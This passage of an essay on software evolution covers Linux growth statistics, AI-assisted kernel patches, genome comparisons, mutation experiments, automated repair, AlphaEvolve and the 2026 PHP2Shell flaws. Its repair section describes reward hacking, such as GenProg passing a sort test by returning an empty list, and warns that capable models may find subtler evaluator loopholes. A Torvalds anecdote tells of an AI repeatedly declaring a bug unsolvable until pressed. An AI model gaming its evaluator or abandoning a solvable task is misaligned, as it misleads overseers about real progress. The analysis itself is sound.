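Lehman's laws can be used to check whether all this led to decay. Lehman and his colleague Turski expected large systems to grow more slowly as they got bigger. In Turski's model, the growth in each release equals a constant effort divided by the square of the system's current size, because programmers have to consider how every part might interact with every other. Size then rises roughly with the cube root of the release number, so a system needs about eight times as many releases to double in size.

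Linux looked like a good candidate for such a slowdown, since volunteers prefer writing new code to restructuring old code. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured 96 versions up to January 2000 and found the opposite. Leaving out comments and blank lines, they fitted the size of the development versions with

Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055,

where Y is the number of lines and X is the number of days since version 1.0. The formula gives growth of about 250 lines a day at the beginning and almost 1,100 a day after 2,000 days. It fitted the data very closely, with a coefficient of determination of 0.997.

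It is also still fairly accurate. It gives 32.9 million lines for 1 November 2026. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reproduces a count by the site Phoronix, which found 31.4 million lines of code on that day, or 41.6 million with comments and blanks. Some counts for the earlier version 7.2 came to 43 million, so the total evidently depends on the method. The match must be partly luck, because the new count covers kinds of files that Godfrey and Tu left out, and growth has not followed a smooth curve in between. Torvalds predicted in 1999 that growth would slow as the kernel matured, and his mistake supports his own low opinion of foresight.

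Drivers explain much of the growth. They made up more than 60% of the code in 2000, and Godfrey and Tu observed that they are relatively independent of one another and of the rest. If a new driver interacts with only a small part of the kernel, adding it takes about the same work whether there are a hundred others or a thousand, and the slowdown Turski described does not apply. The core that every machine needs was a very small part of the source, and a working copy of Linux included only 15% to 50% of the files. So Linux could grow quickly because somebody had designed a good boundary between drivers and core.

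That boundary separates programmers' work much better than it contains damage. Linux is a monolithic kernel, which means that most operating-system services, including drivers, run in one privileged program. A flaw in an obscure driver can therefore endanger the whole machine that loads it.

Godfrey and Tu also mention FreeBSD, a rival to Linux that chose to grow more selectively. At the time, its developers examined outside contributions more carefully than Linux's developers did and tested more stringently. As a result, FreeBSD supported fewer devices and developed more slowly. Godfrey and Tu did not compare the two systems' faults, which would have been more useful for assessing safety.

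### Eight laws and 810 versions

Israeli and Feitelson later ran a much larger test. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, they analysed all 810 full releases from March 1994 to August 2008, judging most trends from graphs rather than statistical tests.

The laws of continuing growth and continuing change clearly held. The kernel kept gaining functions. About half of its files at any time were drivers or code for particular processors, much of it written in response to new hardware. Growth was faster than linear up to version 2.5, but closer to linear in the 2.6 series, which began in December 2003. Feitelson later found that a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, best fit the whole record.

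The law of constant work was plainly false if it meant the number of people or the amount of code. It fit better when Israeli and Feitelson measured the share of files that developers touched in each release, which stayed fairly stable. The law of familiarity held within each production series, where little changed, but failed between one series and the next. In the 2.6 series, releases with a lot of growth were nearly always followed by releases with below-average growth, much like the ripple in OS/360. They found only anecdotal support for self-regulation and feedback in general.

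The researchers could not refute the laws of increasing complexity and declining quality, because both make an exception for software that is maintained, but they still measured what had happened in Linux. They counted the points in each function (a named block of code that does one job) where the program chooses between paths, then added one, so a function with three such points scores 4.

The median score fell from 4 in 1994 to 2 after early 2003. About 15% of functions scored above 10 in version 1.0, compared with about 8% in recent versions. A measure of maintainability that combines complexity, length and comments also improved. Some of the improvement came from deliberate repair. One function had scored almost 600 because it handled many kinds of request in one long list of cases. The developers replaced the list with a table, and the score dropped to 6. But most of the improvement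 in the average came from adding many small, simple functions.

At the same time, the number of the worst functions, those with a score of 50 or more, rose from 15 in version 1.0 to about 400 in the 2.6 series. One industry scale classes anything above 50 as untestable. The high-scoring functions were usually in drivers or in code for particular processors, and many of them survived from one version to the next. The falling average is good news for people who maintain a typical piece of Linux, but an attacker needs only one bad function, and there were far more of them by 2008.

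Neither study compares Linux with a planned kernel of similar size and purpose, so neither shows whether a plan would have produced fewer such functions. They do rule out the forecast that a system without an overall plan must become too complex to keep growing, since Linux had kept growing for 14 years.

### Who knows what in 2026

Linux now changes faster than ever. *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025) reports 14,639 changes in the version 6.16 release cycle, which was already a busy one. The table compares its figures with those in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) and the October record reported in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). None of the figures include commits that only merge other people's work.

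| Version | Released | Changes | Developers | First-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

Developers made about 300 changes a day during the nine weeks that version 7.3 took. Newcomers made up 15% of the developers in July 2025 and 27% in October 2026. Many of them won't stay long enough to learn much about the kernel. Of the 5,424 people whose first contribution was to a 5.x version, 36% never contributed to another release, and a little under 20% were still contributing in 2025.

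Nobody could follow all of this, and the developers have organised the work so that nobody has to. In late July 2026, Brown (2026), in *-next status as at v7.2-rc5*, told Torvalds that 8,523 changes were waiting in the integration copy, including 1,353 from the graphics developers, 587 from memory management, 301 from networking and 279 from one of the sound trees. Brown was still seeing many conflicts between the subsystems' changes, and slightly more build failures than usual. Each group knows its own part of the kernel, and the integration copy can reveal where the groups' assumptions disagree only when the disagreement stops the code from merging, building or passing a test.

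Knowledge is also more concentrated than the number of contributors suggests. In version 6.19, which had 2,141 developers, 20 maintainers gave about 47% of the signatures that people put on patches written by others. Meta's employees wrote 2.6% of the changes but gave 11.8% of those signatures, because Meta employs several important maintainers. A few dozen people have met McVoy's demand that somebody keep an eye on the kernel, each by watching one part of it.

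### Torvalds and the machines

Torvalds attributes much of the recent growth to AI. By early November, the merge window for version 7.4 had brought in a record 19,671 commits, compared with the usual 15,000 or so. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that he credits AI tools with a surge of bug fixes and suggested patches, although developers often end up rewriting the patches. He thinks the expectation that 7.4 will get long-term support may also have played a minor part.

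His explanation is hard to check. Developers should add an "Assisted-by" tag to patches they wrote with AI's help, and Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that this tag could settle the matter. Only 31 changes in version 7.0 had the tag, but Corbet thought it clear that many people were leaving it off. In version 7.2, about 5% of changes had it. The consultancy BayLibre reports 16,418 changes for that version, which means about 820 were tagged. The total had risen by 2,167 since version 7.0, so acknowledged AI patches account for little more than a third of the increase. The tag also misses bugs that an AI tool finds and a person fixes, and Torvalds said in August that reviews by AI tools had led to the many late fixes.

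Torvalds now emphatically supports AI tools, but not uncritically. In May he complained that a flood of AI reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to GamingOnLinux (2026). At a conference in Mumbai he withdrew his earlier estimate that AI makes programmers ten times as productive, admitting it was guesswork. It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* also reports his warning that it can take hours to tell an invented bug from a real one. But on 14 July he told the mailing list that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who objected could copy the code and start their own project, or walk away.

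In an August message that the programmer Willison reproduces, Torvalds described a very difficult hunt for a bug in a graphics driver. An AI did much of the drudgery. Several times it declared the problem unsolvable and offered to write a report instead, but when he insisted, it went on adding test code and analysing the results. Trying variations took less human work because the AI did much of the trial and error, but Torvalds still directed the search by setting the goal and refusing to give up.

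Reviewing patches has not become easier as quickly as writing them. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in his development stream for version 7.3 were low-priority fixes and clean-ups that AI had prompted. He called the maintainers "completely overwhelmed". *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (Kicinski, 2026) explains that they already compile statistics comparing how much each person reviews with how much they submit. They now also use several AI models to help with reviewing, though he cautions that this help is limited. If similar models write and check the patches, they may well overlook the same mistakes, and the human reviewers who might notice them have less time for each patch.

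## Software compared with bacteria and subjected to random mutation

Torvalds was speaking loosely when he said that the kernel resembled bacteria more than mammals, but researchers have tested the comparison between programs and organisms literally. Some compared the structure of Linux with that of a genome. Others made random changes to working programs, as mutation does to DNA, and counted how many of the altered programs still passed their tests.

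### Linux beside a gut bacterium

In a living cell, many genes carry the instructions for proteins that switch other genes on. Software has a similar hierarchy, because a function usually calls other functions to do parts of its job. A call graph maps which functions call which. *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan et al., 2010) compared Linux's call graph with the network of genes that control one another in the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

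Zimmer (2010), in *Linux Versus E. coli*, explains the method. The researchers had 1,378 known interactions among the bacterium's genes and 12,391 functions from Linux. (That must have been only part of the kernel, which had over 12 million lines by then, or the average function would have been about a thousand lines long.) They put every gene and function on one of three levels:

- A master regulator controls others, and nothing in the network controls it.
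- A middle manager controls others, and something above controls it.
- A workhorse controls nothing, and something above controls it.

Suppose a function that saves a file calls another that writes to the disk, which calls a third that copies bytes in memory. The first is a master regulator, the second a middle manager and the third a workhorse.

E. coli's hierarchy is a pyramid. Zimmer puts under 5% of its genes in the upper two levels, while Live Science's *Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows* gives 10%. Linux's hierarchy is top-heavy, with about 80% of its functions in the upper two levels, sharing a small set of workhorses. It has this shape because programmers reuse code. Someone who needs to copy bytes calls the routine that already does it, so a new feature adds many functions at the top and few at the bottom. If a module is defined as a master regulator and everything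 it controls, directly or indirectly, this reuse causes four out of five Linux modules to overlap with others, compared with 5% of E. coli's.

The most connected parts of the two systems also change at very different speeds. A random mutation in a highly connected gene will probably disturb many processes at once, and the cell is likely to die. Yan and colleagues concluded that selection therefore tightly limits how such genes can evolve. Zimmer complicates this a little, describing the old workhorse genes as the stable ones and saying that the regulators above them have changed a good deal. In Linux, the heavily used generic functions change fast because programmers keep adjusting them. Mark Gerstein, the study's senior author, compared them to busy city streets, which engineers work on most. He said in *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010), "We can do this because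 we are designing these changes intelligently."

This is good evidence that Linux's variation comes from deliberate changes by programmers. A programmer who changes a shared function can find all the code that calls it and change that too, as Cook did for thousands of memory requests. Random mutation would have to make all those changes at once by chance. Nobody planned the whole kernel, but its most heavily used parts have changed in ways that would almost certainly have broken it without foresight.

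### How far one error spreads

Gerstein also said that because so many routines rely on the same few, even a simple update to one of those few can be very disruptive, whereas a cell has more redundancy and less reuse. He inferred this from the shape of the networks rather than from a count of crashes, and a simple calculation suggests that reuse is less harmful than it sounds.

Suppose a system does ten jobs and each job needs five workhorses. If the jobs share no workhorses, the system has 50. With sharing, it might have ten, each serving five jobs. Suppose also that each workhorse has a 1% chance of being faulty, and that a faulty workhorse disables every job that uses it.

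| | 50 separate workhorses | 10 shared workhorses |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that one fault disables | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one fault | 39% | 10% |
| Average number of disabled jobs | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Sharing leaves the average damage unchanged but concentrates it in rarer, larger failures. This is worse for a cell than for a computer, because a cell can't restart after a large failure. Sharing also has two benefits for programmers that the table leaves out. A shared routine gets more use, which should reveal its faults sooner, and one repair serves all its callers. But an attacker who finds a vulnerability in a shared routine may be able to reach it by many routes. Koon-Kiu Yan, the lead author, thought that engineers could build operating systems with less overlap but would lose some efficiency.

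Damage can also spread without function calls. In a monolithic kernel, a faulty driver can overwrite memory belonging to parts that never call it, and a more modular call graph would not prevent that.

Debian, a complete operating system that volunteers build around the Linux kernel, offers a more direct test. It consists of packages, which are programs or libraries that users install as a unit, and many work only if others are present. Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020), in *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, studied Debian's first 14 stable releases. In a simulation, they disabled one package at random, then every package that needed it, and so on until the damage stopped spreading. The average package relied directly on 1.5 others in the first release and about 4.75 in the later ones. Yet on average, a failure disabled a smaller share of the system in later releases.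 The researchers suggest that the damage stays local because packages mostly reuse others from their own part of the system.

This weakens the claim that reuse must make software fragile, but the measure makes Debian look somewhat more robust than it is. The first release had only 486 packages and later ones had thousands, so a smaller share can still be a larger number of packages. Large cascades also became less rare relative to small ones. A cascade ten times as large was about 100 times as rare in the earliest release, but only about 35 times as rare in the latest.

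### The same pattern in genomes and computers

Pang and Maslov (2013), in *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, found a likeness between software and bacteria where Yan and colleagues had found mostly differences. They counted how often each component occurs. For bacteria they had 45,000 families of genes in the genomes of about 500 species, and for software about 200,000 packages on more than 2 million Linux computers. In both cases most components are rare and a few are nearly universal. If f is the share of systems that contain a given component, the number of components with that frequency falls roughly as

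P(f) ∝ f^(−γ),

where γ is 1.62 for the genomes and 1.42 for the computers. Both distributions also have a peak near f = 1. It contains the core components, such as the genes for the cell's protein-making machinery or, on Linux, the compression program gzip.

Pang and Maslov attribute the pattern to dependencies between components. Anyone who installs the Firefox browser also gets the packages it needs, the packages those need, and so on. If K of the N components rely on a package, directly or indirectly, and people choose what to install at random, the package will be installed on about K/N of the computers. Real choices are not random, and the observed relationship was only moderate. The rank correlation between a component's frequency and the number of others that rely on it was 0.47 for Linux packages and 0.30 for bacterial enzymes.

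Their model of how such a system grows is very simple. It starts with a few components, and each new component relies on an average of D older ones, picked at random. In both real systems D is about 2, and the model then implies that the share of components with K dependents falls as K^(−1.5). The share with at least N dependents, in a system of N components, is therefore about N^(−0.5), so the number of components that nearly everything relies on is about

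N × N^(−0.5) = √N.

For 200,000 packages, if all of them connect to the core, that makes about 450. The square root agreed approximately with the data.

Components in this model do not compete, and none is better than another. The pattern requires only that new parts build on old ones. Engineers following a master plan would also produce it if they worked in layers, so finding it in both bacteria and Linux is not evidence that Linux arose by natural selection. Pang and Maslov regard it as a general property of layered, modular systems.

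Their result corrects one part of the earlier comparison, Gerstein's claim that E. coli cannot tolerate generic components. Bacteria clearly have enzymes that many other enzymes rely on. Yan and colleagues recorded which genes switch on which other genes, while Pang and Maslov recorded which enzymes make the substances that others need. A bacterium can therefore have separate chains of gene control even though many of its enzymes rely on the same ones.

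Bacteria also resemble software in how they acquire parts. They pass genes to one another as well as to their offspring. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes*, Maslov calls them "the ultimate BitTorrents of biology," after a file-sharing system. Linux computers likewise take packages from a common pool, so good components spread easily, but a vulnerability in a core package also ends up on nearly every machine.

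### Random changes to working programs

Programmers generally expect a random change to break a program. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested this on 22 programs with over 150,000 lines of code between them. Fourteen were ordinary working programs, such as the search tool grep and the web server lighttpd. Four came from a collection that researchers use to study testing, and four were short sorting routines. The team used three kinds of mutation:

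- **Delete** removes a randomly chosen statement.
- **Copy** duplicates a statement and inserts the duplicate at a random place.
- **Swap** exchanges two statements.

None of these writes any new code. The researchers applied them both to the source code that programmers write and to the processor instructions that a compiler makes from it. Each variant received a single mutation. If it still passed the program's whole test suite, they counted the mutation as neutral. A program's mutational robustness is then

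R = variants that compile and pass every test / all variants.

The average was 36.8%, and no program scored below 21.2%.

A routine that sorts three numbers into ascending order shows how a change can be harmless:

1. Compare the first two numbers, and exchange them if the first is larger.
2. Do the same with the second and third numbers.
3. Do the same with the first two again.

The input 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Deleting any step breaks the routine. Without step 3, for example, it stops at 2, 1, 3. Copying any step to any position is harmless, because the extra comparison either puts two numbers in order early or changes nothing. Swapping step 2 with either neighbour breaks the routine, and swapping steps 1 and 3 does not count as a mutation because they are identical. If the three operators are used equally often, a third of the mutations are neutral.

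Seven of the fourteen working programs also scored exactly 33.3% at the source level, although they include an image converter, a database and a programming language. A program gets that score if one of the three operators is always harmless and the other two never are. The identical scores may be a coincidence, but they suggest the percentage depends a good deal on the choice of operators. Schulte and colleagues admit that a competent programmer could devise operators to produce almost any level of robustness, though they consider theirs simple and natural.

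They also suggest that decades of careless edits and market pressure have made programs tolerant of change, much as evolution did with organisms. The sorting routines count against this, because 21% to 30% of their mutations were neutral even though each routine is only a few dozen lines taken from a website of example code. There are many ways to write a correct program, and some are one edit apart.

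### Neutral, or merely untested?

A mutation can pass the tests because the tests are poor. If the only test of the three-number routine is the input 2, 1, 3, every mutation above passes, including the deletions. The tests for the working programs ran less than 40% of the code on average, and those for the image converter ran 0.8%.

Schulte and colleagues anticipated this and mutated only code that the tests actually run. Robustness averaged 26.7% for the sorting routines, whose tests exercise every instruction, 29.8% for the research collection, which has thousands of tests per program, and 43.7% for the working programs. They also examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that did not matter, and six did some unnecessary work. The researchers concluded that at least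 29 of the variants behaved differently from the original in some way but would pass any fair test.

The manual check is the best part of this answer because it shows that poor testing does not explain all the neutral mutations. The comparison between groups is less convincing. The paper describes the differences as small, but 43.7% is more than one and a half times 26.7%. Bubble sort's robustness rose from about 26% to 84.8% when its test required only that it compile and run without crashing. An image library called tiff, with ten tests, scored 90.4% at the level of processor instructions. The music encoder oggenc scored 22.1% at that level with one set of tests and 72.3% with another. A quarter to a third therefore seems a reasonable estimate for well-tested code, and the higher figures are probably due in part to weak tests. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) found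 the same general effect with a different tool and programming language.

Mutations that pass a program's tests can still fix bugs or introduce them. In a second experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each program. They then ran tests for the planted bugs, which they had held back. The variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, across eight programs, mostly by changing another part of the program to work around the bug. But only 207 of the 55,000 variants fixed anything. A full account of the benefits would also have to count any new faults that the mutations introduced and the original tests missed.

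### Passing the tests without fixing the program

GenProg, a program that automatically repairs other programs, applies selection to this kind of variation. *ARJA* (2017), which describes a later repair system for Java, explains how GenProg works. The user supplies a faulty program, some tests that it passes and at least one that it fails. GenProg makes a population of patches by deleting, replacing and inserting statements. It combines parts of different patches, much as sexual reproduction combines genes, then mutates them and repeats the process. It stops when a patched program passes every test or when it reaches a limit.

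A candidate's score, or fitness, is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

F = w₁ × (old tests still passed) + w₂ × (failed tests now passed).

Selection can build a repair gradually only if partial repairs score better than none. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) points out that they often don't, because usually only one test exposes the bug. A patch that is halfway to a correct repair then scores no higher than the original program, so selection can't favor it.

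The wrong program can also satisfy the score, as an early trial at MIT Lincoln Laboratory showed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, reports that researchers gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to be out of order. The researchers had written the tests with human programmers in mind, and no human programmer would have submitted that solution. They could have ruled it out by also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

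The problem extended well beyond one sorting program. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) compares two assessments of GenProg on the same 105 bugs. Le Goues and colleagues counted 55 as repaired because a patch passed all the tests. Qi and colleagues also required the patch to be correct and acceptable to a developer, and counted only 2. The second standard involves some judgement, but only very large differences in judgement could explain a gap of that size. A version of GenProg for Java correctly repaired 5 of 224 bugs. The Java researchers still thought the basic idea was sound, because four of those five were bugs that no other method they tried had repaired correctly.

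In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), Joel Lehman, who is not the Lehman of the laws, distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects. Reward hacking occurs when a search raises the score without achieving the goal, as with the empty list. In another well-known case, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk by rewarding them for moving forward, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over in the right direction. Negative side effects occur when the search achieves the goal but does damage that the score doesn't measure. An example would be a patch that fixes a bug but removes an untested feature. Both problems arise from the score, so they can occur however the variants are produced.

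### Language models as a source of variation

The operators in GenProg and in Schulte's experiments rearrange statements that are already in the program. A language model can write new ones, and it can take account of what the program is for. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites an early system that used this ability to search for programs, which its developers described in *Nature* in January 2024. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, followed in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe its main loop:

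1. A person explains the problem, provides a simple starting program and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles the new versions, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best of the correct versions go into the database, and the loop starts again.

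AlphaEvolve preserves variety in its database because, if it kept only the highest-scoring programs, they would soon all be close relatives and the search might get stuck on a mediocre idea. It can divide the population into "islands" that develop mostly separately, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

This meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution, since the higher scorers leave more descendants, which inherit most of their code. But the variation is directed, even more clearly than in Linux, because the language models work from a written statement of the goal. The mutations can also be large, because a model can replace a whole method at once, whereas GenProg would have to assemble the replacement from statements elsewhere in the program.

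The approach has produced new mathematics. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely any efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems. One is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with a significant number of state-of-the-art results. The method does not depend on one company's system, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative that can run on models anyone may download. CodeEvolve beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same budget. It also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks, though this comparison is less rigorous because it uses AlphaEvolve's published scores instead of a new run. *CVEvolve* (2026) applies the same general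 approach to processing scientific data.

Mathematics suits this kind of search because an evaluator can often check exactly what the mathematician wants. If the task is to place as many points as possible without breaking a rule, the evaluator can count the points and check that they follow the rule. Even so, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Much of the planning that would once have gone into writing the program went into designing the score.

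Better mutations don't remove the need for this. A language model given a description of sorting is unlikely to offer an empty list as the answer, but if it did and the evaluator gave it the top score, the loop would keep it. A more capable model may also find subtler loopholes than random edits would. In AlphaEvolve, the user writes the evaluator and the search changes only the candidate programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to the agent's own code.

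The work on encryption is a harder case than pure mathematics. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data it cannot read, but the calculations are slow, so faster code is worth searching for. An evaluator can time the code and compare its output with known answers. Security is much harder to score because it depends on what an attacker might do with inputs nobody has thought to test. If the score covers only speed and correct output, a fast version with a vulnerability scores higher than a slower version without one.

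## PHP and the security of software that grew without a plan

People who choose a programming language for a website can easily see whether it makes the site work, but not whether it contains vulnerabilities. PHP, which runs on web servers to build pages and process what visitors send back, did extremely well under that kind of selection. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites estimates that more than 70% of all websites use it.

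### One man's home page

Rasmus Lerdorf wrote the first version of PHP in 1994 as a few small programs that maintained his home page and recorded who read his online CV. He published them in June 1995 as Personal Home Page Tools. Other people wanted more features, and the tools gradually turned into a language. In the interview *PHP, Behind the Mic* (2003), Lerdorf said that he had never intended to write a programming language, had no idea how to, and "just kept adding the next logical step on the way."

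Some of those steps are still visible. Early PHP looked up functions by the length of their names, which worked best when the lengths varied widely. Lerdorf told PHP's developers in 2013 that he had chosen names of different lengths for this reason, when PHP had fewer than 100 functions and he was its only user. Programmers still use `htmlspecialchars`, a function name from that period, because removing it would break a vast number of websites.

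By the time PHP dominated the web, people had planned some of its most important parts, though nobody had planned the whole. In 1997 Andi Gutmans and Zeev Suraski, two students in Israel, rewrote the core because they found it too weak for an online shop, and they went on to design the engine that arrived with PHP 4 in 2000. Each "logical step" in PHP's growth also had a purpose.

### How accretion leaves vulnerabilities

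One danger is that new parts interact with old ones in ways nobody has tested. PHP's memory limit, for example, exists so that a single runaway request can't use up a server's memory. When a request exceeds the limit, PHP stops it wherever it is, so every other part of the core must leave its data in a safe state at every point where it might allocate memory. A programmer who adds a feature ten years later can write code that is correct by itself but unsafe if something stops it halfway, and ordinary tests rarely cover that case.

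In 2004, the security researcher Stefan Esser found a serious flaw involving PHP's memory limit. According to *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Calif, he thought his method of attack was too dangerous to publish. Calif found a related flaw 22 years later.

Compatibility also preserves bad decisions. Early PHP turned whatever a visitor sent into variables in the program. This feature, called register_globals, was convenient for someone writing a small form, but it let visitors set variables that the programmer had assumed only his own code would set. PHP's developers switched it off by default in 2002, but so many sites relied on it that they did not remove it until version 5.4 in 2012.

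PHP's developers have less freedom to change its internals than Linux's developers, who can rearrange the inside of the kernel. Outsiders have written thousands of extensions that depend on PHP's internals, so even an invisible change to the core can break them.

Finally, a flaw in a shared component exposes everyone who uses it. Barnes (2026) explains in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the two flaws PHP's developers repaired in October 2026 affected every installation that serves web requests. WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) urged site owners to act, although the flaws were in PHP, not WordPress, the publishing system they had chosen.

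One fix should also protect everyone, but only if everyone installs it. Greig reports that a count found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them ran versions too old to receive updates from PHP's developers, and only 85,000 ran the newest release available before the emergency. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

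This third danger comes from sharing, so it would exist even if PHP had followed a perfect plan. The second comes mostly from popularity, since mistakes in a carefully planned language would also be hard to withdraw once millions of people used it. A plan might have prevented more of the first kind, for example by defining from the start the points at which PHP may interrupt a request.

### The flaws of October 2026

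Researchers named the two flaws PHP2Shell. Both could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes them in general terms. In one, a request that ran out of memory at a particular moment could leave internal data half built, and PHP could later use it as if it were complete. In the other, a fatal error could leave PHP relying on memory that belonged to an earlier request.

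OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists the affected versions as 5.4.0 to 8.5.11. Version 5.4.0 appeared in March 2012, which makes the flaws about fourteen and a half years old. They entered long after Lerdorf's scripts had given way to a professional engine. Several people came close to finding them earlier:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Esser finds the first serious memory-limit flaw | He keeps his method of attack private |
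| 2020 | A user reports that PHP fails to clean up after running out of memory | Developers make little of the report |
| 2024 | A developer sees the first signs of the present memory flaw | Work on a repair stalls |
| August 2026 | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz report working or likely attacks | The repair becomes the top priority |
| 21 October 2026 | News of the flaws has leaked | Developers release the repair a day early |

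In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out what PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025) calls the first comprehensive audit of PHP's core in over a decade. Quarkslab found 27 vulnerabilities but still judged the code favourably, according to Heise's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. While repairing one of the 27, a core developer noticed the memory problem. The security team then worked out several repairs. According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), one broke compatibility, another gave attackers a new way to overload servers, and a third required changes to thousands of extensions. The team decided by consensus, nobody had yet shown that an attack was possible, and the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

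The selectors had seen this flaw but could not see the harm it would do, whereas the harm from breaking thousands of extensions was obvious. The case therefore differs from those covered by the argument about hidden flaws, in which selection leaves flaws in place because the selectors cannot see them.

AI helped researchers find flaws in PHP's code. PHP's developers had scanned it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the scan evidently did not settle how serious the problem was. Calif began its own audit on 30 July, funded by OpenAI and using its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and Google's security company Wiz did so on 24 August. Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because so many others had already searched PHP with AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif believed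 its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. The firm's researchers knew Esser's work from 2004 and asked about similar flaws.

The developers planned to publish the repair on 22 October. The flaws' official identifiers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October, after a forum user unknowingly broke the embargo, as Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Then Chainguard, a software distributor with advance access to the repair, released it early, so attackers could study it before most users could install it. The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Companies and governments took down hundreds of websites on 21 October,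 the day the repair came out.

However, the expected wave of break-ins did not arrive. By 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes were all on decoy servers that the researcher Adel Karimi had set up to favour the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

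That picture changed slightly in the following weeks. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from that period, including one from Dream Research, which said it had found traces on 25 October of a campaign that took over 25 real servers. The attackers had combined a PHP flaw with one in an operating system's kernel. Twenty-five is very few compared with 5.1 million. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted, but we can't tell from the low number, since it may partly be a result of the reaction.

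On 19 November PHP's developers fixed 17 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one came from an incomplete fix for the October flaws. *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) explains that it again involved PHP stopping in the middle of a task, this time while writing a file. Fifty years before, Belady and Lehman had described faults in OS/360 left over from earlier repairs.

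### Whether time removes flaws

One case can't show how long vulnerabilities usually last. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) asked whether software improves with age like wine or spoils like milk. They followed OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, through 15 versions over seven and a half years. They identified which version had introduced each reported vulnerability.

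They found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the code when the study began, and that 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since then. People reported these original vulnerabilities less often as the years passed, and the statistical evidence for this decline was strong. But the decline was slow. The median lifetime of the original vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, counting only from the start of the study. OpenBSD's security improved with age, but its developers were deliberately searching for flaws, so the result does not show what happens to old code that nobody examines.

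Alexopoulos, Brack, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied several large open-source projects. They estimated when programmers had introduced each vulnerability from the history of the lines that the repair changed. The average lifetime was about four years, but it varied from around two in Chromium to around seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the share of vulnerabilities that survive for t years is

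S(t) = e^(−t/τ),

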